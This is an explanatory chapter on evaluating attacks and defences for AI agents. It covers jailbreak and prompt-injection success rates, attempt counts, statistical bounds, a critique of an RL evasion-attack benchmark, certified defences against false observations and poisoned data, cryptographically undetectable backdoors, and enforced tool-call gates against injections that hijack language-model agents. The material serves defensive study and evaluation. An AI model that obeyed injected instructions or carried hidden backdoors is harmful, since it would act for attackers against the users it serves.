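*On Task, Off Track* (2026) tests attacks that push an agent towards an incorrect action close to the user's task. On AgentDojo, it reports success rates against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash of 16.4% and 32.2%, labelled "@1" and "@3". If "@3" has its usual meaning of success within three attempts, independent attempts on equally vulnerable tasks would have given about 42%. The lower reported rate suggests that some tasks are more vulnerable than others.

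The number of attempts can also determine which attack looks better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses, the second on a single response. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had success rates below 60% on the same model with about 50 attempts, though a different judge scored them. An attack that gets N attempts should therefore be compared with a control that repeats the plain request N times.

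If the tester has stored M attempts at a task, of which k succeeded, there is no need to estimate pᵢ first. The chance that a random choice of N of them includes a success is

1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the chance for five attempts is 45%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this method and describes how it can fail. In one test, a hundred "attempts" used the same text on a model with randomness switched off, so they were nearly copies of one another. Counting the distinct responses catches this error.

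Predicting success beyond the number of stored attempts requires a model of how vulnerability varies. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of tasks that survive then falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α is fitted to the data. With 100 attempts per request, they predicted jailbreak success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on the first attempt but stronger by the fifteenth.

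The beta model assumes that no task is completely immune. If attackers break 60% of tasks in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the model predicts that they will break 84% in 1,000 attempts. But if the remaining 40% are immune, the true figure will still be 60%. A tester should check a few of the unbroken tasks with many more attempts before relying on the prediction.

Some attackers get only one chance, so they need an attack that works reliably. For this case, *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. In the example where half the tasks are immune, almost no tasks meet that standard after ten attempts, although the attack succeeds at least once on 45% of them.

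### Many settings of one attack

An attack usually has adjustable settings, and attackers can vary them between attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that papers often report only the best setting's success rate. They propose publishing the distribution of success rates across settings, along with two summaries. Variant sensitivity is (best − mean)/best, calculated from those success rates, and is zero if every setting works equally well. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks.

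Researchers tested two jailbreaks on small open models, using 100 harmful requests. For PAIR, they tried each of three prompt templates at three conversation lengths, giving nine settings. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests, and the mean across all nine was 39.7%. At the greatest length, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of requests.

The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in that cipher. The researchers varied how many letters the cipher left unchanged and how many teaching examples the model received, for a total of 36 settings.

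| Target | Best setting | Mean | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

In these trials, the effect of a setting depended strongly on the agent. With the setting that made the attack succeed on 81% of requests to Mistral-7B, it succeeded on only 1% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. A tester who tuned the attack on Mistral-7B and reused that setting would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B was almost immune.

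The summary figures depend heavily on which settings the researchers included. Variant sensitivity on Mistral-7B was 0.80, which Maple and colleagues take to mean that the best result overstates typical performance by a factor of five. But 15 of the 36 settings never worked, and adding more settings that fail would raise the figure. On all three models, the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't in cipher. Among the six settings of that kind on Mistral-7B, the mean success rate was 65.7% and the sensitivity was only 0.19. The full grid mainly shows that the cipher made the attack less effective.

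Union coverage is less sensitive to useless settings, since they add nothing to it, but it combines the effects of variety and repetition. With 36 settings, the attacker gets 36 attempts at each request. Running the best setting 36 times would show how much of the rise from 81% to 100% comes from using different settings. The experiment has no such control, and Chouldechova and colleagues' result suggests that repetition alone could contribute a lot.

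The same distinction applies to prompt injection. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), an attack that used the most effective of several phrasings for each task succeeded 2.5 points more often than one that used the best single phrasing for every task. An attacker gets that advantage only by trying several phrasings or by knowing in advance which one will work.

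### After zero successes

If an attack never succeeds in n independent trials, its true success rate could still be above zero. The exact 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For an agent that resists one attack in each of 129 browser scenarios, the bound is 2.3%. An attacker with 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 90% of the time, so a perfect test score may offer little protection against persistence.

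The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the situations the claim is about, and that the check never misses a success. It also applies only to the attack tested, so a better attack could succeed every time even if the bound is correct.

Trials are often not independent because testers write many scenarios from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With about ten scenarios per template and a correlation of 0.1, 129 trials are equivalent to about 68 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 4.3%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence for the final figure.

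Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the one before. A second trial must start again with no information from the first, preferably with another attacker. If all 100 messages fail, treating them as separate trials would give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, but one failed campaign can rule out only success rates above 95%.

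A failed campaign can be useful evidence of robustness if the attacker reliably beats vulnerable agents and seldom beats robust ones. Suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable agents and 10% of acceptably robust ones. Failure is then nine times as likely for a robust agent as for a vulnerable one, so a failed campaign reduces the odds that the agent is vulnerable by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead beats 85% of robust agents, failure reduces those odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against vulnerable agents, testers have to run the campaign on agents they already know to be vulnerable.

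Comparing two agents' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper bound on one. By Kaur's calculation, 299 independent trials without a successful attack put the bound just under 1%. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1% takes about 3,700 trials of each agent for 80% power in a one-sided test.

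## A published test grid, examined

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) describes a software library for testing control agents against evasion attacks and reports results for 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. This test grid is a good one to practise judging because it crosses all its factors, covers several budgets, and is described in enough detail for a reader to find its weak points.

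### The grid

Mohan and colleagues trained six agents, one for each combination of three algorithms and two tasks. The algorithms were deep Q-networks (DQN), PPO, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns continuous actions such as how far to turn a steering wheel. In the LunarLander task, the agent receives eight numbers describing its spacecraft. In the Highway task, it receives 25 numbers describing its own car and the nearest traffic.

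All three attacks use gradients. They are the single-step attack, the iterated attack with ten steps, and a sparse attack that changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration. Seven defences process the observation before the agent receives it. For example, smoothing averages the last three observations, and feature squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels. Outlier clipping moves unusual readings back towards the normal range, and a detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one that looked clean.

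The grid has 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations, counting "no attack" and "no defence" as options. Each combination ran at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three seeds per budget and 40 episodes per seed, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

The score is the agent's average return over the range of budgets, divided by its clean return, so 1 means no damage. The budgets are unevenly spaced, so if the average joins the points with straight lines, the result at 0.025 counts for 40% of the score and the result at 0 for only 5%. A score of 0.590 could mean a steady loss at every budget, or no loss up to 0.01 and then a fall to about 0.37 of the clean return.

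The table gives a small part of the results.

| Task | Agent | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | Single-step | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander | DQN | Iterated | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander | PPO | Iterated | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
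| LunarLander | SAC | Single-step | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.387 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| LunarLander | SAC | Iterated | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway | DQN | Iterated | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway | PPO | Iterated | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway | SAC | Iterated | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

The iterated attack lowered SAC's score by 41% on LunarLander but did not lower it on Highway. Smoothing raised the LunarLander score from 0.590 to 0.752 but cut the Highway score almost in half. Leaving PPO aside, smoothing helped in six of the twelve pairings of agent and attack and hurt in the other six, although Mohan and colleagues write in their abstract that it "consistently achieves strong performance".

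On LunarLander, outlier clipping and the detector did far more harm than any attack. With the detector, DQN scored −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 under the three attacks. These scores barely differ, so the detector must have caused nearly all the damage. Perhaps it flagged the normal motion of a falling spacecraft as an attack and left the agent flying on old readings.

Scores for each defence with no attack would test this directly, but the published table omits all 48 combinations without an attack. It also omits an eighth column, for a defence that rescales and clips the readings, so it prints only 126 of the 192 results.

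### PPO agents with suspicious scores

PPO on Highway scores exactly 1.000 in all 21 published cells. Rounding the readings to 16 levels or averaging them over three steps changes what the agent observes but not its score, so its driving can't depend much on those observations. That is probably the only reason it resists the attacks.

PPO's best average reward during training, 28.1 per episode, is close to what a car would earn by always choosing "slower" and never crashing. In the default settings listed in the Farama Foundation's *Highway* documentation, an episode lasts 40 seconds, with one decision per second. The agent earns more the faster it drives between 20 and 30 metres per second, and slightly more in the right-hand lanes. The foundation's code rescales each step's reward to lie between 0 and 1. A car that always chooses "slower" settles at 20 metres per second. If it never crashes,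 it earns 0.67 per step in the leftmost of the four lanes and 0.73 in the rightmost. With a random starting lane, that averages 28.0 per episode.

Other ways of driving could also average 28, so the match isn't proof. Running an "always slower" controller for 120 episodes and counting how often an attack changes PPO's action would settle the question without new training.

The same calculation casts doubt on the other Highway agents. DQN's best training average was 19.1, well below what always choosing "slower" should earn, so its scores near 1 also come from a weak driver. SAC's best was 163.5, although the default settings allow at most 40, so its task must have differed, for example by having longer episodes or more frequent decisions.

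Mohan and colleagues conclude that Highway "remains largely robust to attacks", but earlier results from the same group conflict with this. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN agent that averaged 30.63 on Highway. The single-step attack cut that to 5.87 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. The earlier attack may have had a larger budget, but the agent also drove much better before the attack, so its score had further to fall. In *Robust reinforcement learning for autonomous systems*, AImotion Bavaria, the institute where the research took place, also describes highway scenes as showing "sharper degradation under attack" than merging traffic.

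The budget in the new grid is not trivially small either. Under the scaling in the Farama Foundation's observation code, a change of 0.05 shifts another car's reported position by about 10 metres along the road, or its reported speed by 4 metres per second. An agent that uses its observations of other cars should sometimes react to a change of that size.

PPO has the opposite problem on LunarLander, where its undefended scores range from 1.282 to 1.471. Mohan and colleagues warn that these scores don't reflect real robustness, because the agent was barely better than a random one and small disturbances sometimes helped it. Its best training average was 122.5, compared with 214 for PPO in SLM Lab's *Discrete Benchmark*.

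PPO's score also divides by a clean return that was probably close to zero. If DQN's and SAC's clean returns matched their best training averages, their scores with outlier clipping correspond to returns between about −120 and −250. If PPO did about as badly with outlier clipping, its score of about −16.6 implies a clean return of only 7 to 15 points, and its score of 1.428 under the iterated attack implies a gain of 3 to 6 points. That gain could easily be chance, because even a good PPO agent's returns vary by more than that between episodes. Zheng, in *PPO LunarLander-v2*, reports a mean of 248.6 and a standard deviation of 22.2 over 100 episodes.

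Reporting the raw returns would show how much of this comes from the arithmetic, but the agent also needs retraining. That should take little compute, because Zheng trained the better agent on an ordinary computer's processor in about 760,000 steps.

### Attacks that may be too weak

The single-step attack hurt DQN more than the iterated one on both tasks. On LunarLander the scores were 0.793 and 0.848 respectively. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step is enough to push the observation into a region where the agent chooses a different action. That could explain why the single-step attack works, but not why the iterated attack works less well.

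The step size could limit the ten-step attack. Each step is a tenth of the budget, so a reading reaches the edge of its allowed range only if the gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. If the gradient points one way for seven steps and the other way for three, the reading ends up only 40% of the way to the edge, whereas the single-step attack always moves it all the way.

Another possibility is that the iterated attack does find a higher loss, but the loss poorly predicts the agent's return. Comparing the losses the two attacks reach would distinguish these explanations. If the iterated attack's loss is lower, larger steps and several random starting points should help, but if it is higher, the attacker needs a different objective. The gap might also be partly noise, which is hard to judge because the table has no intervals.

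The limits on the attacks differ too. For DQN and PPO, the attacker may change every reading by up to ε. For SAC, the length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²), may be at most ε, where δᵢ is the change to reading i. Moving all n readings by ε gives a change of length ε√n, so the attacks on DQN and PPO could be up to 2.8 times as long as SAC's limit allows on LunarLander, and up to five times as long on Highway.

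SAC's loss on LunarLander is therefore more striking than it looks, because the iterated attack damaged SAC more than DQN even though the attack on SAC had a tighter limit. On Highway, the tighter limit may partly explain why SAC lost nothing. Attacking SAC again with a separate limit of ε on each reading would show how much the tighter limit mattered.

A further weakness of the results with defences is that the library gives an attack the observation, the policy and some settings, but not the defence. The attack therefore computes a change meant for the undefended agent, which the defence then alters. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could plan for it. Shifting a reading by +ε, +ε and −ε over three steps moves the average by only ε/3, but holding the shift at +ε for all three steps moves it by the full ε. SAC's 0.752 with smoothing was therefore measured against an attacker who didn't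 know about the defence, and an informed one might undo much of the gain.

The library lets users fix this by writing a custom policy that contains both the smoothing and the original agent, so that the attack computes gradients through both. A learned attacker such as SA-RL, which needs no gradients, would also work. Mohan and colleagues list black-box attacks as future work.

### Three seeds, one agent

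"Three random seeds" almost certainly means three sets of test episodes here, rather than three training runs. The paper reports one training result per algorithm and task, and its example code loads a single saved DQN agent before testing it with seeds 0, 1 and 2. The instructions for the released RoAd-RL package do the same. Each row therefore describes one trained agent, however many episodes it played. A different SAC agent might have scored 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.590.

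The library calculates each episode's seed from only the test seed and the episode number, so every attack and defence is tested from the same starting conditions. This removes one source of noise from comparisons between cells. It also means that, if the agents act deterministically, about 40,000 of the 115,200 episodes duplicate others, because all three attacks do nothing at a budget of zero and the runs without an attack don't change with the budget.

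Even with more training runs, the grid couldn't isolate the effect of the algorithm on Highway, because the algorithms don't all use the same kind of action. DQN and PPO choose from a short list of actions, such as "change lane left" or "slower". Built-in controllers then steer the car and hold its target speed, according to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* documentation. SAC controls the throttle and steering directly. Smoothing makes the agent's information slightly out of date, which could matter much more for an agent that has to steer. This might explain why smoothing hurt SAC on Highway but hardly affected DQN. PPO can learn either kind of action, so training it both ways would test the explanation.

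### What the grid supports

Mohan and colleagues built the library because researchers in this field mostly write their own test code, which makes results hard to compare. Schott and colleagues describe the same problem, and call two other libraries, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium, young and less mature than those for general machine learning. The grid succeeds as a demonstration of software because it runs three algorithms, three attacks and a range of defences through one pipeline, and users can add their own. The released version doesn't match the paper exactly. Its description lists a filter based on principal component analysis but no detector, so users may have to write the detector themselves to rerun those results.

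The paper also presents the grid as a set of robustness baselines for later work, which requires more of the numbers.

| Claim | Does the grid support it? |
|---|---|
| Small false readings can harm these DQN and SAC agents on LunarLander | Yes, because a successful attack is enough |
| Outlier clipping and the detector badly harm these agents on LunarLander | Yes, though the missing results without an attack would show it more directly |
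| Smoothing can help an agent on one task and harm an agent trained by the same algorithm on another | Yes, for these two SAC agents |
| Smoothing protects against an attacker who knows about it | No, because the attacks ignore the defence |
| Agents on Highway are robust | No, because two of the agents are weak drivers and the third faced tighter limits |
| PPO is more robust than DQN or SAC | No, because neither PPO agent had learned its task well |
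| SAC is generally more vulnerable than DQN to iterated attacks | No, because there is one training run of each per task |

### The cheapest improvements

Mohan and colleagues could improve their published test grid without new trials by adding each defence's results with no attack, the raw returns at each budget, and the spread between episodes.

Beyond that, the best use of a small budget would be to follow up the contrast in SAC's results with smoothing. Four more training runs on each task would bring the total to five per task. The tester would run all ten agents with and without smoothing, both unattacked and under an iterated attack that takes the smoothing into account. At 120 episodes per condition and one well-chosen budget, this comes to

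2 tasks × 5 agents × 2 defence settings × 2 attack settings × 120 = 4,800 episodes,

or about 4% of the original number. With the comparisons paired within each agent, five agents may well be enough to confirm a loss as large as the one on Highway, while the smaller gain on LunarLander could need more.

The next priority would be to replace the weak agents. A new PPO agent for LunarLander should at least approach SLM Lab's score of 214 before anyone attacks it, and new DQN and PPO agents for Highway should clearly beat a car that always chooses "slower".

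## What the results can and cannot show

Mohan and colleagues' grid showed that two agents on LunarLander could be harmed, but it did not show that the agents on Highway were safe. Data that settle one claim can be nearly useless for another. The table lists five claims that testers make, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| An attack on this agent exists | One reproducible success, and a control in which the agent behaves properly without the attack |
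| The agent is at least this vulnerable | Fresh trials of one fixed attack, and the lower end of the confidence interval |
| Agent A is more robust than agent B under stated conditions | Equal effort in attacking both, similar competence, and several training runs if the claim is about a training method |
| The result will hold in a new environment | Tests in several environments that represent the new one |
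| No attack within this budget can succeed | A proof that covers every such attack |

A stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, a proof that nobody can beat an agent at Pong implies nothing about how well the agent would play another game.

### Successes and failures

Let L*(e, B, m) be the largest loss that any adversary with budget B can cause agent m in environment e. The loss L(e, a, m) from any attack a within that budget is a lower bound on L*, so one successful attack proves that the agent is vulnerable. A failed attack leaves L* almost as uncertain as before, even with a statistical bound calculated from zero successes, because a stronger attack may exist. For example, PA-AD caused larger losses in Ant agents that had looked robust under SA-RL.

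An attack success rate is also not the probability that an agent will be hijacked in use. The expected number of successful attacks is

tasks × share of tasks with an attack × attack success rate.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails a day, one email in 50,000 contains an injection, and 5% of injections work. The agent will then be hijacked about once every 100 days. If injections become a hundred times as common, it will be hijacked about once a day, even though the success rate hasn't changed. A benchmark that puts an attack in every test case can't measure how common attacks are. Attacks may also be more common against agents that are easy to hijack, because attackers have more reason to target them.

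### Certificates against false observations

The strongest claim in the table needs an upper limit on L*, which attacks can't provide. A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated set can change an agent's action or reduce its return below a stated value.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify agents that choose actions by their Q-values. They first change the agent, so that it adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of each observation and averages the resulting Q-values. Averaging keeps the values from changing abruptly, so a small false reading can't overturn a clear preference. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's action stays the same if the length of the attacker's change, √(Σ δᵢ²), is at most

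r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1, q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.4, then r is 0.055. With 10,000 noisy copies, allowing for sampling error at the 95% level lowers this to 0.051.

That is a small change for an image. Spread evenly over the 100,800 colour values of an Atari screen, it is about 4% of one brightness level per value, though an attacker could put the whole change into a single value and shift it by 13 levels. More noise can increase r, but it also blurs the differences between actions. In the game Freeway, some robustly trained agents played normally even with σ = 4. In Pong, a σ of 0.01 to 0.03 suited nearly all the agents.

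Certifying the return is harder, because one changed action leads to new observations. One of CROP's methods runs the agent with noise in many episodes and no attacker. If an attacker can change each of H observations by a length of at most ε, the median return under attack is at least the p′ quantile of these noisy returns, where

p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ).

For 500 steps, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, p′ is 1.3%, so the guaranteed median is only about the first percentile of the noisy episodes. Doubling ε reduces p′ to about four in a million, so 10,000 episodes are too few to give any bound.

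Another method follows every action that the attacker could cause, builds a tree of all the resulting episodes, and takes the lowest return as a certified lower bound. For some agents, this bound matched the return under a gradient attack over a wide range of ε, so the two together gave L* exactly. Other agents had equal returns under attack but very different certified bounds. The tree can grow exponentially, so Wu and colleagues limited it to 200 steps on Atari games and 10 steps on CartPole and Highway.

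The tree method's overall confidence can be low. If each state has 95% confidence and the attacker can affect N of the states in the tree, the confidence in the whole bound is 0.95ᴺ, or 36% for 20 states. Wu and colleagues expect N to be small in practice, but they allow the attacker to alter every observation. Using 99.9% confidence per state would raise the total for 20 states to 98%, but the certified changes would be somewhat smaller.

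Later researchers have tried to obtain better certificates through training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) aims to maximise the certified radius, r. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises variable returns,

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)] ≈ E[G] + (β/2) Var[G],

where G is the return and β is negative. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified values, even when the certificate was for the ordinary average return. On LunarLander, the values improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A machine-maintenance task suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine early, so a false reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision, but an agent that is too cautious pays for needless repairs.

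Li and colleagues limit the total change over an episode, while CROP limits the change at each step. A limit of 0.01 per step allows a total length of 0.22 over 500 steps, so the two papers' limits can't be compared without converting one to the other.

### Certificates against poisoned data

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that in some environments an attacker cannot steer an agent towards a particular policy by changing the rewards only slightly. A certificate for a trained agent, however, has to cover attackers with any goal. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, obtain one by using a fixed rule to sort the recorded training episodes into 50 groups, training a separate policy on each group, and letting the policies vote on every action.

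Adding or removing one episode affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 40 policies vote to move forward and 10 to wait. Each switched vote narrows the lead by two, so after 14 changes to the data, moving forward still wins by at least 26 to 24. Replacing an episode counts as two changes because it can affect two groups, so moving forward is also guaranteed to win after seven replacements.

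The table shows the average number of changes that left an action the same, and how voting affected clean performance. All the policies are deep Q-networks.

| Task | Changes tolerated | Return of one policy trained on all the data | Return of 50 voting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

The Breakout returns varied so much between runs that the apparent loss in return is uncertain. Wu and colleagues attribute Freeway's stability to the game itself, since going forward is nearly always right, while a Breakout player has to change direction often. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can withstand only about 25 changes to the dataset, however large it is. The Freeway dataset had 121,892 episodes, so the largest certified share was about 0.02%.

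*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses differential privacy, adding noise during training so that a few episodes can have only a limited effect on the resulting policy. If returns can't be negative, the expected return after poisoning is at least e^(−λ) times the clean return, apart from a small correction, where λ grows with the number of poisoned episodes. A λ of 0.69 therefore guarantees about half the clean return. Unlike COPA's return bound, this one doesn't require an environment without randomness or a short list of actions.

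Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees half the return on Freeway with 7.17% of the episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In numbers of episodes, this is a sevenfold improvement, from about 10 to about 70. The percentages differ 900-fold because Liu and colleagues used a much smaller dataset, with only 976 episodes. When they compared the methods on single actions at similar clean performance, theirs tolerated an average of 58.7 poisoned episodes on Freeway, against 10.1 for COPA. The difference on Breakout was much smaller, 7.6 against 6.6.

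Each certificate covers only certain attacks.

| Certificate | What it covers | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| CROP, action | A change to one observation of length r or less | Larger changes, and whether the action was a good one |
| CROP, median return | Changes of length ε or less at every step | Attackers who react to what happens during the episode |
| CROP, lowest return | The same changes, including by attackers who react | Other starting states, random environments and longer episodes |
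| COPA | A limited number of changed episodes in the training data | Tampering with the training program, and false observations after training |
| Liu and colleagues, return | A limited number of changed episodes or single steps | The same, and an unlucky training run, because the bound is an average over runs |

All of these certificates apply to the agent with added noise or voting, so a developer who removes those features to save computing time loses the guarantee. The observation certificates don't help much against an attacker who moves real objects in front of a camera, because that can change the image by far more than r.

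### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever builds a classifier can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In one construction, the builder adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature triggers the builder's chosen output, and every other input goes through the original network. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference from the original network.

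Someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature check. A second construction, for a simple type of network with random features, prevents this. The builder trains the network correctly on clean data, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers used in training. Even someone with the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the result from a network trained with truly random numbers.

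A policy that picks from a fixed list of actions is a classifier of observations, so the signature construction works for agents too. Behavioural tests therefore can't prove that an agent from an untrusted builder has no backdoors.

The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary poisoned agents are undetectable. An attacker who can only add documents to a training set controls neither the network's design nor its random numbers, and can't be sure that training will produce the backdoor. The backdoor may also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger, or leave traces in the weights. Even without cryptography, it can be hard to find, because there are about 209 billion possible triggers made of eight lower-case letters. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, for example, scored normally on standard benchmarks.

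The theorem is also about detecting backdoors, so it doesn't rule out protecting against them. CROP's proof relies only on the averaging, so its action certificate holds for any network, including one with a hidden backdoor. A trigger that changes the observation by less than r therefore can't change the action.

### Two agents with no successful attacks

Certificates of this kind require a measure of how much an attacker has changed an observation, and there is no natural way to measure this for text. For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent to a certificate is a program that blocks certain tool calls regardless of the model's output.

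*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared a pair of enforced restrictions with a pair of common defences that relied mainly on the model's behaviour. In the enforced pair, one program refused risky tool calls unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and another checked details such as the recipient. The other pair combined a prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions with a keyword filter. Yin tested each pair against 360 attacks on DeepSeek-chat. A third of these attacks succeeded without a defence, but none succeeded against either pair.

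The attacks failed for different reasons. With the enforced restrictions, the model attempted the attacker's tool call in 49.7% of cases, and the programs blocked every attempt. With the other pair, it attempted the call in 23.3% of cases but usually left out details the call needed. The filter contributed little, since 20% of attacks got past it when it was the only defence.

The agent with enforced restrictions completed all 20 ordinary tasks when no attack was present. The other agent completed none, so the fact that it resisted every attack is weak evidence that it is robust.

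Yin then tested both in AgentDojo's banking suite, with 576 cases each.

| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Prompt-based pair | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Enforced restrictions | 0.5% | 79.7% |

The success rate for the prompt-based pair was no longer zero once the agent was doing useful work. The difference between the two defences, 11 successes against 3, is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.056). Yin also reports 6.2% against 0% on a third benchmark, JADE, but that is one success against none in 16 cases. Even zero successes in 16 trials is compatible with a true rate of 17%.

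The enforced restrictions had gaps too. All three successful attacks changed the user's password. The program treated password changes as risky but checked only the recipient, which a password change doesn't have. The check on emails never ran because it looked for a field called "recipient", and AgentDojo's email tool calls the field "recipients". An enforced restriction protects only against what its code checks, but a tester can find such mistakes by reading the code, whereas nobody can yet tell from a model's weights when it will stop refusing.

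### From the test to deployment

In theory, a result from a simulator can carry over to the real world if the two are similar enough. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's sensors work the same way in both. Suppose also that, at every step, the probability of any event differs between simulator and reality by at most η. After t steps, the chance that the two have diverged is at most tη, so the expected returns differ by at most

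ηH(H − 1)/2.

The same limit applies under attack, because a fixed attacker can be treated as part of the agent. With η = 0.001, the difference is at most 5 points out of 100 in a 100-step episode, so a certificate from the simulator would still be useful. In a 1,000-step episode, the difference could reach 500 points out of 1,000. Testers rarely know η. A rare event missing from the simulator, such as a flooded road, can also matter more than the simulator's average accuracy.

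Yin's results for language-model agents show that a finding from one set of tasks may not hold in another. The enforced restrictions clearly reduced attack success in banking, but made no significant difference in the travel, workspace or Slack suites. In Slack, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time with the restrictions and 7.9% without. A list of approved recipients works best when the user pays the same few people. Even in banking, one task requires the agent to pay a new landlord whose account number is the one the attacker uses in other cases, so the list must either block a legitimate payment or allow those attacks.

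A short trial in the real deployment, with harmless attacker goals, would test whether the result still holds there. The trial needs only a few of the strongest attacks and their controls to reveal a large difference.

### How results age

A result can also become outdated because attackers improve, even if the agent and its environment stay the same. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stronger a new automated attacker was than the attacks published with three benchmarks. The new attacker proposes reasons an agent might fail, tests them on practice tasks, and then gets one attempt at each new task. The targets were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models. The table gives average success rates.

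| Benchmark | Agent | Published attacks | New attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | Claude Code | 65.2% | 77.4% |
| AgentHazard | Codex | 54.8% | 74.8% |
| AgentDyn | Claude Code | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| AgentDyn | Codex | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| DTap | Claude Code | 48.6% | 47.6% |
| DTap | Codex | 37.1% | 36.7% |

On AgentDyn, the published attacks would have made both agents look much safer than they were. On DTap, the published attacks were still as good as the new ones, so a benchmark's age alone doesn't show whether its attacks are out of date. The best of five other automated methods did about as well on AgentDyn as the published attacks, at 11.3% and 6.6%, so a tester who had tried only those five methods would have had little reason to distrust the old results.

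Part of the improvement may come from the models that developed the attacks, because Mao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for their own method and Qwen-3.7-Max for the others. This makes it harder to tell which method is best, but either way real attackers can now do more than the published attacks suggest.

Low attack success rates become outdated fastest, because a better attack can overturn them at any time. A demonstrated vulnerability remains until someone changes the agent. A certificate remains valid as attacks improve, because it already covers every attack within its assumed budget. But that budget can become unrealistic, for example if poisoned data becomes easier to plant.

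### Reporting a result with its conditions

Yin's banking test, published in October 2026, used four types of fixed injection against DeepSeek-chat in AgentDojo's banking suite. With a gate that allowed payments only to six approved accounts, the injections succeeded in 3 of 576 cases (0.5%, 95% interval 0.2 to 1.5%), compared with 4.3% without the gate. The gate also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 86.6% to 79.7%. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, and each case ran once. "The agent resists 99.5% of prompt injections" would be a poor summary of these results because it omits the attacker, the environment and the drop in completed tasks.
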